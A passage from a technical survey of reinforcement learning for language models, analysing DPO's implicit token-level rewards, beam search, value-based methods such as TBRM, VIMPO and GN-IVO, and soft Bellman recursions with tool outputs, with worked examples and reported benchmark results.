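The correction magnifies noise. At success rates near 0.5, the difference between two averages of 256 samples each has a standard error of 0.044. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the correction raises this error to 0.44, which is too large for the estimate to be useful.

For DPO, the comparison would need soft values, which could be estimated from the average of exp(R/β) over continuations by the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues compared the log-ratios with errors they had inserted, not with measured values. Their examples therefore suggest that the log-ratios respond to errors, but not that the log-ratios are the right size.

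### Beam search

The second experiment used beam search. With five beams, the program extends each of five partial texts with possible next tokens and keeps the five results with the highest total log-probability.

Rafailov and colleagues argue that, for an optimal policy, this is the same as searching with a value function. A value-guided search over the next few tokens, a_0 to a_K, would maximise

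Σ_t [ r(s_t, a_t) + β log π_ref(a_t | s_t) ] + V_soft(s_{K+1}).

From the token-level derivation of DPO, each term in brackets equals β log π*(a_t | s_t) + V_soft(s_t) − V_soft(s_{t+1}). The intermediate values cancel in the sum, and the last one cancels with the value at the end, which leaves

V_soft(s_0) + β Σ_t log π*(a_t | s_t).

(The paper has a minus sign before the first term, which doesn't affect the argument.) V_soft(s_0) is the same for every candidate, so the best candidate is the most likely one. The program needs no separate prefix scorer because the token probabilities already reflect future rewards.

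This holds only for the optimal policy π*. Any trained model is optimal for some reward, so beam search on it is a value-guided search for that reward. But if the model is far from optimal for the annotators' reward, the search is guided by a different reward. A wider search is also more likely to find texts that the model scores too highly.

The KL-optimal policy is a distribution to sample from, and even with a perfect model, its most likely response may not have the highest reward, because the search objective includes log π_ref. An example is the tree with β = 1 and only one ending for A. With one beam, the search picks B, which has a probability of 0.505, and then the good ending, for a total probability of 0.369 and a reward of 1. With two beams, it finds the more likely response, A, which has a probability of 0.495 but a reward of only 0.6.

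Rafailov and colleagues tested beam search on 256 held-out posts, using DPO models trained at three values of β. GPT-4 compared each summary with the one people had preferred in the dataset. Five beams raised the win rate by 10–15% over one beam, similar to the gains from controlled decoding. At a win rate near 50%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the result.

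With more than five beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. In one case, the 20-beam version finished its summary and then copied the original post. Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to over-optimisation, in which a search exploits flaws in a learned reward. The scoring rule may also contribute. Many beam-search programs rank texts by their average log-probability per token rather than by the total, which falls with every added token. Copied text raises the average because each of its tokens is nearly certain.

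A larger model trained with PPO on the same task showed a similar pattern. Two beams improved its summaries and made them shorter, but with five or seven beams the summaries were longer and worse. This fits the theory, since PPO's objective has the same optimum as DPO's. But it also fits a simpler explanation, that most summarisation models benefit from a little beam search and get worse with a lot of it. Running the same search on the model before preference training would help distinguish these explanations.

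### Falling likelihoods

The third experiment concerned a surprising pattern in DPO training: preferred and rejected responses often both become less likely, with the likelihood of rejected responses falling further. The loss allows this because it depends only on the gap between the implicit rewards of the two responses.

Rafailov and colleagues explain the fall with an identity. If the reference model picks the token, the average implicit reward is

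E[ β log( π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s) ) ] = −β KL( π_ref(· | s) ‖ π(· | s) ).

The right-hand side is zero when training starts and becomes negative once the policy moves away from the reference model. On the tree, the optimal policy's implicit reward for a whole response averages −0.191.

The average covers everything the reference model writes, so it doesn't imply that preferred responses become less likely. The good B response, for example, becomes much more likely. To connect the identity with preferred responses, Rafailov and colleagues point out that developers usually make the reference model by fine-tuning on those responses. If the reference model reproduces the distribution of preferred responses exactly, the average over them must fall too.

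Real fine-tuning is inexact. If p_w is the distribution of preferred responses, then

E[ log( π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) ) ] = KL(p_w ‖ π_ref) − KL(p_w ‖ π), where y comes from p_w.

The preferred responses therefore become less likely on average only if DPO leaves the model further from the distribution of those responses than the reference model was. When Rafailov and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning, the average implicit reward showed little trend and stayed above zero for the preferred responses, which agrees with their account.

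The identity doesn't support the token-level reading in particular, because it holds equally well when the whole response is one action. It also doesn't show that the fall in probability is harmless, because it applies to any policy that differs from the reference, including a worse one, and doesn't identify which responses gain the lost probability. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that DPO may be moving probability from all the responses in the data to responses outside it, which could cause overfitting.

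### Training on selected tokens

If implicit rewards identify the important tokens, a small DPO model could choose what a larger model learns from. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, test this idea with a method called SePO:

1. Train a small model, the oracle, with DPO.
2. Score every token in the dataset by the log-ratio of the oracle's probability to its reference model's.
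3. Keep the 30% of tokens with the highest scores in each preferred response and the 30% with the lowest scores in each rejected one.
4. Train the larger model to raise the average log-probability of the first group relative to the second.

The oracles had about a billion parameters and learned from 61,135 preference pairs. A GPT-4-class model judged the trained models' answers to the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, a test of instruction following. SimPO is a useful comparison because its loss also uses average log-probabilities and no reference model, but it trains on every token.

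| Model | Before training | DPO | SimPO | SePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 2.3% | 5.7% | 5.2% | 6.3% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4.2% | 10.2% | 8.0% | 10.9% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 1.6% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 4.6% | 8.5% | 9.6% | 10.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 12.0% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 15.5% |

With 500 prompts, a win rate of 10–15% has a standard error of around 1.5 points, so most of SePO's leads over the runner-up could be noise. But SePO came first for all five models, which is harder to attribute to chance.

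Changing the oracle gives better evidence that the scores contain useful information. Pythia 6.9B's win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark was 9.15 points higher when a 1.4-billion-parameter oracle selected its training tokens than when a 70-million-parameter oracle did. When the TinyLlama oracle was trained on less than 40% of the pairs, the TinyLlama model trained on its selections did worse than before training. These results show that the choice of tokens matters, but they don't test whether the log-ratios are accurate soft advantages, because SePO uses only the order of the scores.

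Token selection may also suit some tasks better than others. In mathematics and coding, SePO had the best score in only 40% of comparisons. Yang and colleagues suggest that skipping most tokens breaks up the chain of reasoning that the model needs to learn.

SePO helped when the training data was poor. Training Llama 2 13B with DPO on an older, lower-quality dataset lowered its Arena-Hard win rate from 12.0% to 10.6%, while training it with SePO on the same data raised the rate to 13.6%. SePO's oracle may have left out many of the tokens that would have made the larger model's responses worse.

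### Adding scores from outside

Li and colleagues instead get finer feedback from another model. In 2D-DPO, GPT-4o scores every sentence for helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity. The training program combines the five scores into one weight w per sentence and replaces each token's implicit reward with

β w log( π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s) ).

It then pairs the highest-scoring sentences of the preferred response with the lowest-scoring sentences of the rejected one.

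The weight has the same effect as changing β for each sentence. The soft Bellman equation allows β to differ between prefixes, but all the tokens that could follow a given prefix must share the same β. GPT-4o scores each sentence as a whole, so two sentences with the same opening can have different weights. The weighted log-ratios are therefore not exact soft advantages.

On Arena-Hard, 2D-DPO raised the win rate of Qwen2-7B-Instruct from 25.1% to 30.3%, and ordinary DPO raised it to 29.4%. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the win rate rose from 25.4% to 27.0% with 2D-DPO and to 25.9% with DPO. The confidence intervals extend about two points in each direction, so the test detected little benefit from sentence-level scores. Even a large gain wouldn't have shown that DPO assigns credit well by itself, because GPT-4o supplied those scores.

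### Separating the reward model from the generator

Chen, Yang and colleagues argue that one network shouldn't both generate text and assign rewards. A poorly trained generator can be confident about a wrong token, and its confidence affects the reward. Dividing by the reference model's probability removes confidence that the two models share, but it can produce extreme rewards when the reference probability is very small.

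Their alternative, Q-RM, is a separate network that gives each token a score Z(s, a). It learns from the same kind of preference pairs, with the loss

−log σ( β [ mean Z(preferred) − mean Z(rejected) ] − γ ),

where each mean is over the tokens of a response and γ is a fixed margin. A second model then learns to write by reinforcement learning, with Z in place of the Q-function.

The link between Z and the optimal Q-function depends on two approximations. The derivation starts with a softmax over Z, as in a language model, and drops the normaliser by assuming that the optimal policy is nearly deterministic. It also treats a term that varies between pairs as the constant γ. Q-RM is therefore closer to a reward model that averages token scores than to an exact Q-function, although it may still be useful for training.

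The main experiments used reward models based on Llama 3 70B to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, which started with accuracies of 63.1% on GSM8K and 27.6% on MATH.

| Training signal | GSM8K, PPO | MATH, PPO | GSM8K, REINFORCE | MATH, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward per response | 66.3% | 27.2% | 67.6% | 29.6% |
| DPO's implicit token rewards | 68.7% | 27.4% | 68.5% | 26.6% |
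| Q-RM | 72.2% | 33.0% | 72.1% | 34.5% |

DPO's token rewards did better than a single reward in three of the four comparisons and clearly worse in the fourth. If they were accurate advantages, they should have reduced training noise and helped more consistently. Q-RM was well ahead in all four, so token-level credit learned from whole-response preferences can apparently help. Its lead was smaller outside mathematics. On AlpacaEval 2.0, its length-adjusted win rate with REINFORCE was 27.1%, compared with 26.5% for a single reward.

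The PPO settings put the single reward at a disadvantage. Chen, Yang and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9, which shrinks a reward 100 tokens away to about 0.003% of its size. A single reward at the end of a long solution therefore has almost no influence on the early tokens, whereas Q-RM scores every token directly. This may partly explain their finding that PPO learned 12 times faster on GSM8K with Q-RM than with a single reward, so the REINFORCE results are better evidence for Q-RM.

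A reward model's accuracy in ranking complete responses poorly predicted its usefulness for training. On held-out GSM8K pairs, the single-reward model and the DPO model both identified the better response more often than Q-RM, but the policies trained with them were weaker.

### Generalising to new responses

Ranking accuracy is the usual way to test whether a reward model works on unfamiliar text. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) left open how well DPO policies would generalise compared with policies trained on an explicit reward model.

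*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compares explicit and implicit reward models trained on the same preference pairs, using three language models with 2 or 7 billion parameters. On new pairs from the same dataset, the two were equally accurate. On other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in more than 90% of comparisons. The implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower in the worst case.

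*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin et al., 2025) traces the gap between explicit and implicit reward models to how each computes its reward. An explicit reward model computes it from the hidden state at the end of the response, and that state reflects much of the response's meaning. An implicit reward model computes it from the probabilities of particular tokens, so what the model learns about one wording may not carry over to another.

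Suppose annotators prefer the one-token response "yes" to "no", and training changes only the final layer, which gives each vocabulary token its own weights. The DPO loss depends on log π(yes) − log π(no). The two probabilities share a normaliser, which cancels, so an update changes only the weights for "yes" and "no". The implicit rewards of "sure" and "never" therefore stay equal however long training lasts. Razin and colleagues prove that under these conditions an implicit reward model ranks unseen tokens with 50% accuracy, which is chance, while an explicit one can rank them correctly if their hidden states are similar to those of the training responses.

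With longer responses, the effect can be worse than no learning. Making one phrase more likely takes probability away from its synonyms, because only one of them can fill a given place in the text. Razin and colleagues trained small models to prefer four responses that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed, then tested the models on paraphrases. Explicit reward models ranked every pair correctly, while implicit ones almost always favoured disagreement and were right only 2% of the time.

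DPO can raise the probability of one prefix and lower that of another, even when the two mean the same thing and lead to equally good answers. This is a serious problem for reading log-ratios as values, because such prefixes should have similar soft values. The theory doesn't rule out this behavior, because it describes a model that has learned the whole tree of responses.

The paraphrase test is an extreme case because the models had only eight responses to learn from. In experiments with a large dataset of conversations and models of up to 8 billion parameters, implicit rewards were again less accurate than explicit rewards on paraphrased and translated responses. But they did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were new subjects for both kinds of model. Implicit rewards are therefore weak mainly when the wording changes, not whenever the subject is unfamiliar.

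Some researchers had suggested another explanation, that an implicit reward model has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. An implicit reward model distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for an explicit one, but never generated a valid route.

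A model's implicit rewards can favor correct answers that it almost never generates, because these rewards depend on relative changes in probability. Making correct answers exp(δ/β) times as likely as before, without making incorrect ones more likely, is enough to give the correct answers a reward at least δ higher. At δ = 1 and β = 0.25, that factor is about 55, so an answer with an initial probability of one in a billion would still almost never appear.

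Lin, Seto and colleagues also tested how much the difference in generalisation matters for training. They trained Gemma 2B with DPO, had it answer new prompts, used either an explicit reward model or DPO's implicit reward to pick the better and worse answers, and trained it again on those pairs. After two rounds, its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval had risen from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward model, but only to 11.1% with the implicit reward.

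## Training from the model's own log-probabilities

DPO fits a model's log-ratios to comparisons between responses. If a program can score each response separately, as in mathematics, training can fit the log-ratios to the rewards directly. The log-ratios then replace the critic, so there is no second network to train. The methods that do this depend on a property called path consistency.

### Path consistency

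The token-level derivation of DPO wrote each token's reward as its implicit reward plus V_soft(s) − V_soft(sa), and added these up over a complete response. The same sum works for any part of a response, from prefix s_0 to prefix s_t:

V_soft(s_0) − V_soft(s_t) = Σ_{i<t} [ r(s_i, a_i) − β log( π*(a_i | s_i)/π_ref(a_i | s_i) ) ].

Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that this equation holds along any sequence of actions, whichever policy chose them. They also proved that a policy and a value function that satisfy the equation at every step must be optimal. They used a bonus for randomness instead of a KL penalty. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes their follow-up, Trust-PCL, which uses a KL penalty.

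The bad B response on the two-step tree shows why it matters that the path equation holds for any sequence. The response earns 0, and ordinary multi-step Q-learning would lower its estimate of B's value as a result, even though the optimal policy almost never finishes B that way. The path equation corrects for this by subtracting the bad ending's implicit reward of −0.831, so B's value is 0 − (−0.831) = 0.831, which equals V_soft(B).

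Nachum and colleagues' algorithm, path consistency learning (PCL), trains a policy and a value function to reduce the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. It can learn from old data, including expert demonstrations. The team tested it on a binary tree of depth 20 and on small tasks such as copying strings and adding numbers. PCL did about as well as a standard actor-critic method on the easier tasks and better on the harder ones, and it beat a form of deep Q-learning on all of them.

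A single network can also represent both the policy and the value, with its outputs treated as Q-values. The value is then the log-sum-exp of the outputs, and the policy is their softmax. A language model already has this form. In experiments, using one network was slightly worse than using two on simple tasks but competitive or better on difficult ones.

### Why random transitions bias a squared error

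Squaring the error in a Bellman equation is safe only if the next state isn't random. Suppose that, after some action, the environment tosses a fair coin to choose between a state worth 1 and a state worth 0. The action is worth the average, 0.5, but the training program sees only one outcome at a time. With no immediate reward, its squared error averages

E[ (Q − V(s′))² ] = (Q − E[V(s′)])² + Var(V(s′)).

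The first term on the right is the squared Bellman error. The second would be harmless if V were fixed, but training also changes V and can reduce the loss by moving its values for the two outcomes closer together.

Suppose the loss also includes the squared difference between V(s′) and the reward that follows. The correct values of 1 and 0 then give an average loss of 0.25. Values of 0.75 and 0.25 give the minimum loss, 0.125, so the model learns the wrong values however much data it is trained on.

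The gradient of the true squared error is

2 (Q − E[V(s′)]) (∇Q − E[∇V(s′)]),

a product of two averages over the next state. Using the same sample in both factors correlates them. An unbiased estimate therefore needs two independent samples of the next state from the same state and action, which is why researchers call this the double-sampling problem. In most environments, a program can't go back and take the action again.

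In text generation, each token leads to one known prefix, so the variance is zero and a single sample gives the exact squared error. The per-token error is therefore free of this bias when transitions are deterministic, even if they are non-linear and the vocabulary is large. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (Lianfa Li, 2026) instead attributes the bias to non-linear transitions and large vocabularies, and credits the use of whole responses with avoiding it. Using whole responses helps for a different reason, because the loss then needs only the final reward.

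### One squared error per response

*Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies path consistency to language models. Its method, TBRM, treats the logits as soft Q-values divided by β, with log π_ref included.

One could square the Bellman error at every token. With a single reward at the end, however, the targets for early tokens would depend entirely on the model's own values for later prefixes. TBRM adds up the errors along the response first and squares the total. The intermediate values cancel, and, apart from a constant factor, the loss for a response y is

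( V_θ(x) + β log( π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) ) − R(x, y) )²,

where V_θ(x) is β times the log-sum-exp of the logits at the prompt.

It is easy to see why this loss has the right minimum. If it is zero for every response, then

π_θ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(R(x, y)/β) exp(−V_θ(x)/β).

The probabilities must add up to 1, which forces V_θ(x) to equal V_soft(x) and the policy to be the KL optimum.

V_θ(x) is also the reason TBRM needs only one response per prompt. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the token probabilities, so TBRM can use the overall level of the logits at the prompt to store a value. If the policy on the tree still equals the reference model, the best V_θ is 0.55, the average reward, and the errors have the same sizes as the response-level weights in a policy-gradient method. As the policy improves, V_θ rises towards the soft value, 0.741. GRPO samples several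 responses to each prompt to get its baseline, while TBRM learns a baseline that generalises across prompts.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues compare TBRM with methods that handle the prompt's value differently, by training a separate value network, estimating the value from several responses, or subtracting the errors of two responses to the same prompt so that the value cancels. As in DPO, every token in a response gets the same weight in the gradient.

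### What TBRM's guarantee covers

Yuan, Chen and colleagues prove that training on a fixed set of responses from any policy μ can find a nearly optimal policy. With high probability, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the loss relative to the optimum is at most of order

√( H · C(μ) · ( β² ε_opt + H² d/n ) ).

Here H is the response length, n is the number of responses, d measures the size of the model class and ε_opt is the error left by imperfect optimisation. C(μ) measures how well the data cover the prefixes and tokens that other policies in the class would choose. The theorem assumes that the model can represent the optimal Q-function exactly.

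Yuan, Chen and colleagues prove that, when the loss squares a whole-response error, it is enough for the data to cover individual states and actions. In many MDPs this is a much weaker requirement than covering whole responses, because the mismatch between two policies over whole responses can grow exponentially with length.

It does not have this advantage in text generation, because the state is the whole prefix. The last state and action together make up the complete response, so covering them means covering complete responses. Suppose two policies have a chi-squared divergence, the measure used in C(μ), of 0.01 at every token. Over 1,000 tokens, the mismatch factor is 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. The theorem is still correct, but C(μ) can grow exponentially with response length.

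The experiments didn't test learning from old data either, because each batch came from the current policy. They also used β = 0.002, so if a correct answer earns 1, the reward is 500 in units of β. For a problem that the reference model solves 1% of the time, the log-sum-exp of the optimal logits would be about 495, and every wrong answer would have to become about e⁴⁹⁵ times less likely. Training almost certainly stops far short of that optimum.

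### How TBRM performed

Yuan, Chen and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on about 17,400 competition problems and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. These are the average accuracies:

| Method | Responses per prompt | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.8% | 25.8% |
| PPO | 1 | 32.9% | 41.9% |
| TBRM | 1 | 33.8% | 42.9% |
| GRPO | 4 | 34.6% | 44.1% |
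| TBRM | 4 | 35.3% | 45.4% |

With the same number of responses, TBRM scored about a point higher than PPO and GRPO on average, but it didn't beat them in every comparison. On the 2024 AIME, for example, the 7B model scored 25.4% with PPO and 24.1% with TBRM. An early version of the paper claimed that TBRM "consistently outperforms" both methods. In the abstract published at NeurIPS, Yuan, Chen and colleagues claim only that it "matches or surpasses" them, which fits the results better.

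The savings in computation are clearer. For the 7B model, TBRM used a third less memory and 22.5% less time than PPO. With one response per prompt, TBRM ran 3.1 times as fast as GRPO with four responses per prompt, but scored about a point lower.

Li later applied TBRM to groups of responses to the same prompt, subtracting from each response's error the average error of the others. This cancels V_θ(x), which is the same for the whole group, so he keeps a small amount of the original loss to train it. On Countdown, the share of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts rose from 74% to 84%, but the share solved in a single attempt rose only from 55% to 56%.

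That second figure reached 64% when Li also relabelled failures. If the model's arithmetic produces the wrong number, the program changes the target in the prompt to that number and trains on the result as a success. This works for Countdown because every valid calculation is correct for some target, but many tasks have no natural relabelling.

### VIMPO's recurrence and value loss

TBRM's logits contain token-level values, but its loss doesn't use them to assign credit. Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, derive a token-level advantage from the log-ratios and add it to training. Their value V(s) is the plain expected reward under the optimised policy, with no deduction for future KL cost. At each prefix, the best policy has the same form as in controlled decoding, π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/β)/Z(s), except that Q now assumes that the optimised policy writes the rest.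 Here β log Z(s) equals V(s) minus the KL cost at s. Since transitions are deterministic, Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(sa), and substituting both into the logarithm of the policy gives

β log( π*(a | s)/π_ref(a | s) ) − β KL(s) = r(s, a) + V(sa) − V(s),

where KL(s) is the divergence of π* from π_ref at s. The right-hand side is the exact advantage. The left-hand side needs only the two models' probabilities. It averages to zero over the policy's tokens, as an advantage should, because KL(s) is the average log-ratio.

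Rearranged, the equation gives the value of each prefix from the value of the one before:

V(sa) = V(s) + β log( π*(a | s)/π_ref(a | s) ) − β KL(s) − r(s, a).

To start the recurrence, Kang and colleagues estimate V(prompt) from the average reward of a group of responses. No reward remains after the response ends, so the last value has to be zero. Their value loss is half the square of whatever the recurrence gives instead. For a single final reward, that is

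½ ( Σ_t [ β log( π(y_t | s_t)/π_ref(y_t | s_t) ) − β KL(s_t) ] − (R − R̄) )²,

where R̄ is the group's average reward. The program treats the KL terms as fixed numbers when it computes the gradient. Otherwise the model could lower the loss by changing its probabilities for tokens it didn't sample, without bringing the log-ratios of the sampled tokens into line with the reward.

On the tree, the value loss alone has a fixed point where the prompt has value 0.914. Choosing B adds 0.124 for the log-ratio and subtracts 0.056 for the KL term, so B has value 0.982. The good ending adds 0.169 for the log-ratio and subtracts 0.151 for the KL term and 1 for the reward, which leaves zero.

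As in GRPO, R̄ includes the response's own reward. With eight responses, this shrinks the average target to seven-eighths of its proper size, which has the same effect as making β one-seventh larger.

### VIMPO's token-level advantage

The value loss gives every token in a response the same weight, and when training starts, that weight is proportional to R − R̄. Credit for individual tokens comes from a second loss. VIMPO takes

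Â(s, a) = β log( π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s) ) − β KL(s)

as the advantage, normalises it over the batch and applies a clipped PPO update. At the fixed point on the tree, the advantage is +0.068 for B and −0.314 for A. The good ending after B gets +0.018 and the bad ending gets −0.982.

Away from the fixed point, Â measures only how the policy has already changed. If a token becomes more likely by accident, its advantage rises and the PPO update makes it more likely still, until the value loss corrects the mistake. B also still has a positive advantage at the value loss's fixed point, so the PPO update doesn't vanish there and the combined loss pushes the policy further towards B.

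In an ablation, the model learned from the value loss alone, but more slowly. Adding the PPO update gave the highest training accuracy and moved the policy much further from the reference model.

### Leaving out future KL cost

VIMPO's plain value and the soft value lead to different policies. On the tree, the fixed point of the value loss picks B with probability 0.822, compared with 0.716 for the soft optimum. After B, the policy earns an average reward of 0.982 but incurs a KL penalty of 0.151. Only the soft value subtracts this penalty in the comparison between A and B. VIMPO's policy earns more reward than the soft optimum (0.914 versus 0.874), but its reward minus KL penalty is 0.734, just below the optimum of 0.741.

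TDPO makes the opposite error and gives B a probability of 0.401, because it assumes the reference model will finish the response. VIMPO assumes the improved policy will finish it but doesn't count the penalty for the improvement.

Kang and colleagues chose the plain value so that they could control the KL penalty's effect on the value separately from its effect on the policy update, and so that they wouldn't have to estimate future KL penalties to construct the advantage. They add that other researchers have improved reasoning by weakening or removing the penalty.

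The VIMPO experiments used β = 0.0005. At that value, ignoring the KL penalty on later tokens hardly changes the objective but can change the policy a lot. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to start with either of two tokens, and reaches a correct answer 90% of the time after one and 10% after the other. The soft optimum picks the easier start 90% of the time, while VIMPO's fixed point picks each start half the time because the optimised policy nearly always succeeds after either. The two policies differ by only about 0.0003 in reward minus KL penalty.

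### VIMPO's results

Kang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 54,400 mathematics problems, with eight responses per prompt. In the noisy runs, they reversed each response's reward with 25% probability.

| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.0 | 8.6 | 3.6 | 18.0 | 21.1 |
| GRPO | 79.6 | 19.3 | 17.6 | 33.2 | 37.4 |
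| VIMPO | 81.6 | 21.7 | 20.8 | 34.0 | 39.5 |
| GRPO, noisy rewards | 75.2 | 13.0 | 11.7 | 28.9 | 32.2 |
| VIMPO, noisy rewards | 78.2 | 18.3 | 14.9 | 32.3 | 35.9 |

VIMPO came first on every benchmark, but each method had only one run per setting, and training runs can differ by a point or two by chance. Kang and colleagues tuned VIMPO's two extra coefficients and kept shared settings, such as the learning rate, the same for both methods. They acknowledge that they tested only one model size and one subject and didn't compare VIMPO with a carefully tuned PPO or VAPO. The results therefore don't show whether implicit values are better than a good critic.

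The noisy rows come from only 200 training steps and the clean rows from full training, so the gap between them overstates the damage from noise. The comparison between methods is fairer, and VIMPO's lead grew from 2.1 points to 3.7. Kang and colleagues suggest that VIMPO's PPO update is less sensitive to wrong labels because the reward doesn't enter the advantage directly. Running the value loss alone with noisy rewards would help test this explanation.

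VIMPO has no critic, but its exact KL terms require the full next-token distributions of both the policy and the reference model at every position. This could add a lot of computation for larger models or longer responses.

### Comparing prefixes within a group

*Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization for Language Models* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) introduces GN-IVO, which compares prefixes that share a prompt by their log-ratios, as W2S-AlignTree does. The prompt's value cancels in the comparison, so GN-IVO doesn't need to estimate it.

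In each round, GN-IVO samples K complete responses from a frozen copy of the current policy, π_old, and cuts them all at the same random position. Each prefix's share is its ratio π_θ/π_old divided by the sum of the group's ratios. A cross-entropy loss weighted by exp(R/β) then fits these shares to the rewards of the complete responses.

With the reference model as π_old, the first-token prefix A on the tree always has weight 11.02. The weight of prefix B is 54.60 or 1, depending on the ending, and averages 27.80. The best share for B is therefore 27.80/(11.02 + 27.80) = 0.716, which is the soft optimum. Choi and colleagues prove in general that, with unlimited data and capacity, the loss recovers the soft value of each prefix up to a constant shared by all prefixes of the same length. This constant doesn't affect the policy.

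For stability, however, the implementation divides the weights by the group's total, a step the proof doesn't cover. In the same pair, B's weight becomes 0.832 after a good ending and 0.083 after a bad one. The average is 0.458, so this part of the loss now favours A. Comparisons between complete responses still favour the correct policy, so the result would fall somewhere in between. The error shrinks as K grows, because the total varies less from group to group.

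GN-IVO also replaces π_old with the new policy after every round, so the KL penalty doesn't hold the model near its starting point. Two exact rounds on the tree would raise B's probability to 0.925, the optimum for half the original β.

For mathematics, Choi and colleagues treat each reasoning step as one action. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on MATH problems, and tested the method on dialogue, summaries and prompts for image generators. They report that it achieved higher rewards than standard reinforcement-learning methods.

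### Regressing on the sampler's advantages

Episodes in agent training can take minutes, so the policy that generated a response, the sampler μ, is out of date by the time the response is ready for training. To address this, Zhang penalizes KL divergence from μ instead of from a fixed reference model, and fits the log-ratio log(π_θ/μ) by least squares.

In the response-level version, the log-ratio is fitted to the final reward, and the target is the soft optimum relative to μ. In the token-level version, the target is

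π⁺(a | s) ∝ μ(a | s) exp(A_μ(s, a)/β),

where A_μ is the sampler's ordinary advantage. If the reference model is the sampler on the tree, the first round gives B a probability of 0.401, the same as controlled decoding. But the next round uses the improved policy as the sampler. B is then worth 0.982, and its probability rises to 0.755. Repeated exact rounds would push it towards 1, because no fixed reference model holds it back.

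Computing A_μ would normally require a critic. To avoid one, Zhang writes the error at each token as

d_t = A_μ(s_t, y_t) − β log( π_θ(y_t | s_t)/μ(y_t | s_t) ) − β KL( μ(· | s_t) ‖ π_θ(· | s_t) ).

At every prefix, this error averages to zero over the sampler's tokens. The products of errors at different positions therefore average to zero too, and the expected square of the sum equals the expected sum of the squares. With deterministic transitions, the advantages add up to R − V_μ(x), so one final reward replaces all of them. *Bellman Policy Optimization* (2026) had already proved that a loss of this kind has the same unique optimum as the token-level update. Zhang proves that the two losses are equal, and that one can drop V_μ(x) without changing the expected gradient. The remaining loss is proportional to

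( R − β Σ_t [ log( π_θ(y_t | s_t)/μ(y_t | s_t) ) + KL( μ(· | s_t) ‖ π_θ(· | s_t) ) ] )².

The method needs only one response per prompt, and no critic, group of responses or learned prompt value. Zhang leaves large-scale experiments to future work, so it isn't yet clear how noisy the updates are in practice.

A program again needs independent samples if it estimates the KL terms from sampled tokens instead of full distributions. Even an unbiased KL estimate gives a biased gradient if the program uses the same samples for the error and its derivative. Zhang solves this by drawing at least two extra tokens from the sampler at each prefix and using different draws for each. This requires no additional responses, because the program never continues the text from the extra tokens.

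Zhang also proves that this loss gives the right expected gradient for the token-level update even when transitions are random. Given the prefix and token, the random part of each transition averages to zero, so it doesn't correlate with the token errors and adds only a constant to the loss. Training can't reduce this extra variance by changing the values of the next states, as it could in the coin-toss example, because here those values belong to the fixed sampler.

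## Tool calls and other speakers

An agent that calls a tool or talks with a user writes only part of the text it reads. For example, it might write a search query, and a search engine then adds 500 tokens of results before the agent writes again. The agent's last token no longer determines the next prefix by itself, so the values have to account for text that the agent didn't choose.

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, give the corrected recursion. They treat each message from the agent as one action a, after which the environment returns an observation o, such as the output of a program:

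Q_soft(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[ V_soft(sao) ], where the environment draws o,

V_soft(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a | s) exp( Q_soft(s, a)/β ).

The Q-value is an ordinary average over the outside text, and the soft maximum covers only the agent's own choices. The same equations apply to single tokens. Most tokens trigger no outside text, so the average matters only at a token that ends a message or a tool call.

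Suppose that a tool, rather than the model, determines whether B ends well on the two-step tree. For example, B might query a service that returns a usable result half the time. With the same rewards and β still at 0.25, the value of B falls from 0.831 to 0.5, the soft value of the prompt falls from 0.741 to 0.555, and the optimal probability of B falls from 0.716 to 0.401.

A policy that treats the tool's output as its own choice still picks B with probability 0.716. After the KL penalty, it scores 0.504, worse than the reference model's 0.55.

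The error comes from how the exponentiated values z = exp(V_soft/β) are averaged. These values are 54.60 for the good ending and 1 for the bad one. If the model chooses the ending, z(B) is their arithmetic mean, 27.80. If the tool chooses, z(B) is their geometric mean, 7.39, because the average is taken over V_soft, which is a logarithm. The recursion for z is then no longer linear, and averaging exp(R/β) over complete reference responses no longer gives the soft value. Averaging the plain reward still gives V_ref, whatever the source of the randomness.

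### Optimism in control as inference

The arithmetic mean also appears in control as inference, a framework that turns planning into a question about probabilities. Given that an episode went well, which actions did the agent probably take? Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, attaches a yes-or-no variable to every step, makes "yes" more likely when the reward is higher, and assumes that every answer was "yes". With deterministic dynamics, this leads to the soft Bellman recursion. With random dynamics and β = 1, it leads to

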